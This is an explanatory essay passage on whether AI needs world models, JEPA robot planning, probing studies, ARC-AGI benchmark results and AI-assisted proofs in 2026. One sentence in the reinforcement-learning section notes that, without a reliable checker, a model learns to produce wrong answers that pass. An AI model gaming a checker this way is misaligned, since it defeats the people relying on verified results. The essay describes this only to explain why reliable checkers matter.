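Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this idea to more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun, then still at Meta, was one of the researchers. During training, a program hides patches of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into embeddings, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the embeddings of the hidden ones. The training program then adjusts both networks to reduce the error

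|P(E(x), m) − E′(y)|

where x is the video with patches hidden, y is the complete video, m marks where the hidden patches are, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. E′ is a copy of the encoder whose weights follow the original's slowly. Without some such safeguard, the encoder could reach zero error by giving every video the same embedding, which would be perfectly predictable and useless. The slow copy, which this error never adjusts directly, is there to prevent that.

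Assran and colleagues explain the choice of embeddings with the example of a field of grass. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every blade, even though nobody could know these positions and hardly any task depends on them. A JEPA model can leave such details out of its embeddings and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving ball. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites an experiment that gives this idea some independent support. In it, training a video model to predict, rather than reconstruct its input, made its internal features informative about actions.

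But the most predictable details are not always the ones that matter. A splinter of glass on a kitchen floor is hard to foresee, yet a robot that ignores it may do damage. Developers do not directly choose which details the encoder discards, so only experiments can show whether it has kept the right ones.

### A robot arm in an unfamiliar room

V-JEPA 2 could predict missing parts of a video, but not yet the effect of an action. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for what the operator was trying to do. Each action was represented by seven numbers for the change in the hand's position, orientation and grip.

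To give the arm a task, the researchers showed it a photograph of the desired result. The planner sampled 800 possible actions, and the predictor estimated the embedding each would lead to. The planner kept the actions whose predicted embeddings were closest to the photograph's and sampled new actions around them. After ten rounds, the arm made one movement, the camera took a new picture, and the process began again.

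The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on the full dataset from which V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
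|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials per task, small differences in score could easily be due to chance. V-JEPA 2 even scored higher at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. The large gaps between the two systems are harder to explain that way, and they suggest that a model trained mostly on video can guide actions in a new place.

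Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. Both systems ran on a single graphics card, so the result supports planning with embeddings when computing power is limited. It isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, though, because Cosmos was so slow that the researchers let it consider only 80 actions per round, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

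The researchers also did some of V-JEPA 2's planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system moved on to the next photograph after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they extended, and LeCun makes the same criticism of generating text token by token.

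### Larger JEPA models, and AMI Labs

In LeCun's full proposal, as *VJEPA* (2026) summarises it, an agent would make long plans using a hierarchy of predictions at several levels of detail and over several timescales. It could then plan a trip to the airport without working out every muscle movement on the way to the taxi. V-JEPA 2 predicts at only one level.

Simple scaling has since achieved part of what the hierarchy was meant to do. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They found that prediction error fell smoothly with training compute, and that a curve fitted to smaller models also held for larger ones. Larger models were also more successful at controlling a real arm, with a single photograph of the final state as the goal. In a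 simulated kitchen, only predictors trained with more than 10^22 FLOP solved tasks that require moving an object by a route where some steps don't look like progress. Smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

That threshold is about 1/2,000 of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so there is plenty of room to scale further. But Zholus and colleagues got predictable gains only with a newer version of the encoder, not with the one from V-JEPA 2. LeCun's approach seems to need both scale and the right training task.

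Two other experiments suggest what video alone may leave out. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) tested two planners on the same 50 scenes. The one that used the newer encoder grasped and lifted the object in 27 scenes, and the one also trained to represent touch did so in 43. Contact between a finger and an object is partly hidden from a camera, so an encoder trained only on video may never represent it well. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) joined a JEPA model to a system that turns images and instructions into actions. The combined model picked up a banana about half the time, no better than its rival, π0.5, but π0.5 did not try again after a failed grasp because its training data contained no second attempts. *VLA-JEPA* attributes its model's repeated attempts to human videos that showed repeated grasps, and argues that trying again depends more on knowing when to do so than on knowing more physics.

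LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to spend on world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Michael Rabbat, a co-founder who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said that AMI Labs was still doing research and gave no date for a product, as Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reported in September 2026. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that in late October LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study claiming that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If other researchers confirm this, it will be evidence against the idea that size can substitute for the right training, but they would still need to show that a better picture of the world leads to better plans.

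### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The robot experiments show that JEPA models can support planning, but they don't show that language models have no world model of their own. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined that question in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers from scratch on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, whose street map is small enough to know completely. The transformers never saw the map. They predicted each turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far.

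One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, a second from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. The first network found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of points, and nearly all the turns each network predicted were legal.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a simple game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a network allows the same onward routes after two trips that reach the same corner with the same destination. On a scale where a perfect map scores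 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on wandering scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

They then forced the networks off course. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the chosen direction with a random legal one. The table gives the share of trips that were still valid.

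| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn puts at least one detour into roughly a third of trips. About the same share of trips failed. Although the network had looked like an excellent navigator, a single detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most of the trips that had one, whereas a driver with a usable map would have found another route.

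These networks learned one city from directions alone, so the result doesn't automatically apply to GPT-5. Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on a version of the stricter test, because when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often accepted different further clues after each. Behavioural tests like these can show that a model's answers don't fit one coherent world, but not whether its internal model of that world is wrong or it uses a good one badly.

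### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can instead examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They train a small separate model, called a probe, to read some fact from the activations, such as the position of a piece on a board. Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find that a transformer trained only on records of Othello games had encoded the state of the board, and others have reported similar results for chess and mazes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

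Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such an encoding of space in Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta trained on ordinary text. They gave it made-up sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to recover the relation. The probes were nearly perfect, but this is not very impressive because the sentence contains the word "above". More interestingly, in part of the activations, "left" and "right" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the direction for "above and left" was close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "left", with an average angle of 6 degrees between the two.

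This tidy arrangement appeared only after the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions. In the full activations, the average angle was 67 degrees. The researchers also changed the activations and report evidence that the model uses these directions. The study is evidence that a language model can learn a layout of space from text, which counts against the strongest form of LeCun's claim. But it covers only where objects are, not what happens when something moves them, so it is not yet evidence that a model could plan how to slide a mug.

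Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the taxi network that had learned from random wandering and found a good map in it. They could identify almost every intersection from the activations. To check that the network used this information, they changed its record of the taxi's position to a different corner. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the turn that would be right from the new corner. It never chose that turn without an edit, and an edit with a random corner worked only 8% of the time.

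The routes implied a strange map because the network can confuse one intersection with another. It packs its representations of more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, where they overlap. When the taxi is far from its destination on a long trip, the signal for the current corner weakens and the signal for another can overpower it. The taxi then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. So the network was often losing track of its position on a sound map, although more than a quarter of the trips still failed.

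Beckmann and colleagues' finding does not extend to the networks that produced the best routes. In the one trained on shortest paths, they could reliably identify only 13% of intersections, and it never passed their detour test. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped with forced moves and one trained on championship games did not. Variety in the training data seems to matter more than skill. That could be a problem for learning from text, because people usually write about what they meant to do and what normally happens, and seldom about the wrong turns they might have taken.

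Beckmann and colleagues also tested a training task that resembles JEPA, in which the network had to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This made the network's map more accurate, raising the share of streets they could recover from its activations from 82% to 95%, but success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

### A name for whatever is missing

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how AI compares with human thinking, objects that "world model" has come to stand for whatever AI lacks. The experiments here partly support her. Vafa and colleagues use the term for a complete set of states and legal moves, Tehenan and colleagues for the positions of objects that don't move, and Zholus and colleagues for a network that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. A language model could represent where objects are without being able to predict the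 effects of a robot's actions, so whether language models have world models depends on the definition.

The vagueness of "world model" also makes a forecast hard to prove wrong. If a future model passes every test in this section and then makes a silly mistake in a kitchen, a critic can always say that it lacked a real world model. The term is more useful when people specify which situations and actions the model covers, how far ahead it has to predict, and how accurately. For example, someone could test the claim that GPT-5 cannot predict where a pushed mug will stop to within 5 cm. Marcus's demand for built-in world models can't be tested this way, because a network might learn an adequate one that nobody designed.

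### Learning the world from video

Many developers accept that text provides too little information and expect to solve the problem by adding other data. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world", according to Transformer. Runway, a company known for generating video, has a similar plan for robots. In *Runway*, a sponsored essay written with a newsletter author, co-chief executive Germanidis argues that robot recordings are scarce while video is practically unlimited. Runway therefore trains one general model on video and adapts it to particular uses, including an open robot model called Praxis-1. The essay promotes the company's own products, but its argument is much the same as the one behind V-JEPA 2, which also learned mostly from internet video and needed few robot recordings. The two approaches differ on whether the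 model should predict pixels.

WAM describes PAN 2, a model from Xing's group that predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA model does, and then turns the result back into video. This takes more computation, but people can compare the video with what really happens, which is much harder to do with the numbers in an internal representation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, favour combining world models with language models that also take in images and sound. They argue that these language models can break an instruction into steps but overlook physical constraints, while world models have the opposite strengths. V-JEPA 2 needed people to supply its intermediate goals, and a language model might supply them instead.

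The multimodal route has already produced working robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Sorting known parts in a fixed place is much easier than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, so the figure is weak evidence of general ability. But it shows that a system can be useful in the physical world while it is still unsettled whether the system has a world model.

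If scaling on video succeeds, those who said that text alone would fall short will have been right about GPT-5's training data but wrong that general intelligence needed a new discovery. *RoboJEPA*'s results make that outcome look more plausible than it did in 2023. LeCun could reasonably reply that the smooth gains came from a model that predicts embeddings, and that the comparison with Cosmos, though lopsided, favoured embeddings over pixels. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same video with the same compute, then give their planners equal time in a room neither has seen.

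## Learning from few examples and solving new problems

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, or about 114 years of continuous viewing, while a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice. Many critics of scaling infer that people learn in some better way, and that adding data compensates for a model's weakness without removing it. If they are right, a model could improve enormously on GPT-4 and still lack the human ability to learn from so little practice.

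### A child's words and a model's words

By the earlier estimate, someone who hears eight hours of speech a day takes in roughly 96,000 tokens, or about 526 million over 15 years. The 2022 model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 2,700 times as many. The estimate for a child is high, because few children hear eight hours of unbroken speech a day. At two hours a day, the ratio rises above 10,000.

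The ratio is weaker evidence against models than it seems. A model's training text covers organic chemistry, tax law and medieval history, and no 15-year-old knows much about all of them. A child also sees and touches things while people talk about them. A fair comparison would measure how much text a model needs to match a 15-year-old's grasp of everyday matters, which the ratio doesn't measure.

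### Sutskever's case for a return to research

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left and was running Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known version of the argument in November 2025. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he granted that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model, but said that the teenager has deeper knowledge and would not make the mistakes that models make. He called it fundamental that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

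He was trying to explain why models that do well on hard tests fail in odd ways. For example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and it apologises but introduces a second one. When the programmer points that one out, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models get even more practice than the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations on them. Sutskever also suspects that the teams who design reinforcement learning tasks take inspiration from the benchmarks they want the next model to do well on. If models generalise poorly, this would lead them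 to score very well on benchmarks but do disappointing work elsewhere.

Teenagers may learn to drive quickly because evolution has already given them much of the ability they need. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement. He thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and seen little variety. This weakens the driving example, since a teenager already has superb eyesight before the ten hours of practice. But he doesn't think evolution explains how people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared anyone. If people learn those reliably too, he argues, they probably have a better way of learning.

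This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Although mathematics is new, people may do it with older abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as planning a route or keeping track of who owes whom.

Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because they knew that more data and compute would give a better model, whereas research might produce nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and he thought another hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything. He therefore expected research to lead again, "just with big computers". Research would not always need the biggest computers. AlexNet, the image classifier that began his age of research, took two graphics chips to train, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used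 more than 64.

Sutskever said less about what researchers should look for. He discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, but simple reinforcement learning gives a model no feedback until the end of the game. However, he said training could achieve the same results without value functions, only more slowly, so they can't be the missing ingredient. He believes there is a deeper principle and has opinions about it, but he said that circumstances made them hard to discuss. Like Altman's breakthrough of 2023, the principle has no public description, so nobody else can test it. SSI has much less money than its largest rivals, so Sutskever has a commercial interest in the view that ideas matter more than scale.

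### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Sutskever did not offer a way to measure generalisation, but François Chollet, a computer scientist, had proposed one in 2019. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a person or machine acquires new skills, as distinct from skill at a particular task. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat someone who learned the rules last week, but the beginner may have improved far more per game and could learn a different game tomorrow. On this view, a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data.

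Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) therefore uses unfamiliar puzzles that need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In the first pair of an invented example of the type, a grid contains three blue shapes, and the largest, which is also the leftmost, turns red. The second pair also fits both explanations, size and position. In the third, the largest shape is on the right and again turns red, so size must be what matters. The test grid has five green shapes, and the solver should colour the largest one red. Most people see this almost immediately, but a program that had learned only "the left one turns red" would fail.

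ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is stricter than the definition in OpenAI's Charter. In 2024, ARC Prize offered a grand prize of $600,000 for open systems that solved the original puzzles. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% in five months, but nobody won the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called this strong evidence that the solution did not yet exist and that AGI still needed new ideas.

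Shortly after the contest closed, OpenAI's o3 did remarkably well on those puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder set, concluded from the contest that progress had required more than scaling older deep learning methods. That conclusion is fair, since o3 reasoned at length before answering. But the idea ARC Prize was waiting for already existed, and companies were about to scale it.

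ARC-AGI-2 appeared two years after GPT-4. The two GPT-5 versions in Fourati's comparison scored about 10% and 18% on it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that other systems soon scored higher. The winner among 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and the company Poetiq reached 54% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro at $30 per puzzle. Poetiq's system wrote a candidate program for each puzzle, checked the result and revised the program repeatedly. Each puzzle's example pairs help with the checking, because a correct rule has to reproduce all of them.

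### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to learn from experience that the patrols move and what happens when they get close.

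Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the number of actions the median successful player took. A model that finishes a level by trying everything therefore looks worse than one that understands it quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had expressed the hope that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

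| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Memory between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | As in ARC Prize's early tests |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | As in ARC Prize's early tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | The model's own notes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | The model's own notes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Hidden reasoning and a condensed history |

The first models to attempt the ARC-AGI-3 games scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 0.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both newer than GPT-5. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved either about two-thirds of the benchmark or all of it, depending on the software used with the model.

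Such software, called a harness, describes the state of the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model. It supplies everything needed to solve the game, but the model loses its reasoning after each turn and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserved the hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condensed long conversations so that the model could build on its previous work.

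Memory made more difference than extra thinking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official conditions, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

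The popular comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol is misleading because the two scores come from different harnesses. Under the same conditions, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large increase. The 99.9% score is also legitimate. People remember their own reasoning while they play, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in that respect.

Astra's notes help explain how it played. It used a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models. Marcus had wanted developers to build explicit models of this kind into the architecture, but Astra wrote its own while playing. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote a route finder for the maze game, then added programs for combat and for the patrols, and another to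 compare its predictions with what happened.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

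Still, ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite end, unlike most real-world situations. The action count also doesn't fully match Chollet's definition, because it measures how much experience a player needed within the game but leaves out what the player learned beforehand. Astra had vastly more training than any member of the public. The result therefore refutes the claim that language models can't learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as people do, but it doesn't show that they could do so if trained on only as much data as a child receives.

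The games also cost more for a machine to solve than for a person. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817. Even if that run had included all of the around 150 games ARC Prize had planned for the benchmark, it would have cost about $125 per game, seven times what a person was paid for completing one.

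### Why imitation might stop at what people know

In 2023, Altman asked for new physics. This is a harder test than an unfamiliar game, whose designer knows the solution, because no person could have supplied the answer. He doubted that a system trained to reproduce human text would find it.

Chess illustrates his worry. A network trained to predict the moves of average players does best when it predicts both their good moves and their blunders, so a perfect predictor would play like an average player. If players blunder in different positions, though, the most common move will often be better than a typical player's choice. But pretraining gives a network no reward for being right where everyone who wrote about the subject was wrong, or where nobody wrote anything.

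Reinforcement learning changes what counts as success. Let P(a) be the probability that the model produces attempt a, and let r(a) be 1 if a checking program accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. Training then tries to increase

J = Σ P(a) r(a)

where the sum runs over all possible attempts. J is simply the model's success rate. Pretraining works best when the model's probabilities match those of human writers. J is highest when the model produces only attempts that pass, and it makes no difference whether a human would ever have written them.

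Reinforcement learning can reward a success only after the model has produced one by chance. If one attempt in 1,000 works, a batch of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of containing at least one success, and 5,000 attempts make one almost certain. Rewarding it makes similar attempts more likely, so the next success comes sooner. If only one attempt in a trillion works, the model will probably never succeed and will learn nothing. Pretraining on human knowledge makes useful attempts common enough for the model to find them. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues fit this account, since reinforcement learning sometimes led their network to play correct moves that it had almost never played before.

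The checker has to be reliable, because otherwise a model will learn to produce wrong answers that pass. Mathematics has a very good checker in Lean, a programming language in which people write both a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Lean was well established before the recent AI results. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check his complicated new proof. But Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people had in mind, or whether it is interesting.

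### From old papers to new proofs

GPT-5 did not pass Altman's test. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that it had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list's website, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published and Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding those papers was still useful to mathematicians.

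The next models did much better. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research questions that mathematicians had chosen because the answers were unlikely to be in any training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI systems, with varying amounts of human help, solved over half of them. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points.

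On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's system found that it could, by constructing a vortex that tightens and spins faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

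People were already close to an answer. OpenAI said it had started work on 1 September after hearing rumours about related work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Then a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two proofs.

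### Hundreds of manuscripts, unevenly checked

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the theorems in the code matched the original problems.

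Errors turned up at once. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error in one that affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Some papers depend on others in the release. The one on whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a small share, and Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, but other researchers had hardly begun to read the papers.

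The most thoroughly checked of the major results concerned the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the function equals zero all lie in a vertical strip of width 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, they all lie exactly on the strip's centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge, which narrows further up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie in the outer eighth on either side. As a result, the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16 that is about 10^14, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10^8.

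The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. This could count against the model, because Altman gave little weight to discoveries that combine what people have already written. But generations of mathematicians had both methods available and did not connect them, which could count in the model's favor.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, six weeks after the partial result, Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had described Claude's failed attempt to settle the hypothesis, which produced a smaller result along the way.

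The new proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, with no ordinary paper. Lean's users checked it in a day with several independent programs and confirmed that its theorem was the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). An error is now very unlikely, since all of the checking programs would have to be wrong together.

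As of December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president noted that the rules were written before AI could do such work.

Alpöge says he guided the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his own grasp of some of the mathematics. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page proof without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Those mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, people were able to prove the hypothesis without AI in 2026.

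Few people had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Clay problem by the end of the year. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports both forecasts.

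### New knowledge, but not yet new physics

The models of 2026 proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so systems built on language models can do more than repackage what people already know. Sceptics can use Lean to check some of the most important proofs without trusting the companies. But the companies have mostly used Lean to certify finished proofs, so the results don't establish how much of the models' ability came from training against a checker.

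A proof that nobody understands can still count as knowledge, but much of its value depends on work that people or other models have yet to do. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that an OpenAI proof bore directly on his own research. It made the work simpler, but he doubted that anybody understood why the result was true, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he expects that mathematicians who came to understand the ideas in them could do all sorts of new things, some of them practical.

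Altman's test was physics, and the closest result so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known fundamental forces. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the theory mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted the claim on 10 November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

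The proof strengthens the mathematical foundation of a theory that physicists already trusted. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten called the proof a very important milestone but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The other half of the problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, which might help explain what holds protons and neutrons together. Witten sees no comparable earlier work that a model could build on for that half, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

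### Costs, and work that no program can mark

The cost of a discovery varies enormously. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens for ten results at about $2,000. Leech and colleagues guess very roughly that each October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens. Costs per success also leave out failed attempts. OpenAI's model reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about 11 times more, perhaps $1,000 to $11,000, which is still low compared with a mathematician's salary.

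None of these results measures how much data a model needs. Claude and Astra proved new mathematics after learning from most of what has been published, while a doctoral student can do so after reading a tiny fraction of it. Sutskever's claim that people learn more from each example therefore still stands, although his remark about poor generalisation looks less secure after ARC-AGI-3. The 2026 models have shown that a system can learn inefficiently in training and still solve new problems afterwards.

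Models have shown they can solve new problems where success is easy to recognise. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a game shows when a level is over. A physicist may wait years for an experiment to test a proposed law, and an editor, manager or teacher may never get a clear verdict. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Patel made a related point to Sutskever about young researchers, who learn a way of thinking by talking to a mentor and looking at the mentor's code, without anyone scoring each attempt.

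## What simulating a living being would require

Some people think AI will stay far from human intelligence simply because it is not alive, even if it learns on the job, plans in the physical world and solves problems nobody has solved before. Soon after GPT-4's release, Siemens, in *Has GPT-4 really passed the startling threshold of human-level artificial intelligence?*, summed up the sceptics' view of language models as "Consciousness, the essence of life, is missing." He added that better models were not guaranteed to produce "consciousness or AGI." The passage treats life, consciousness and general intelligence almost as one thing, but a machine or an animal can have one without the others.

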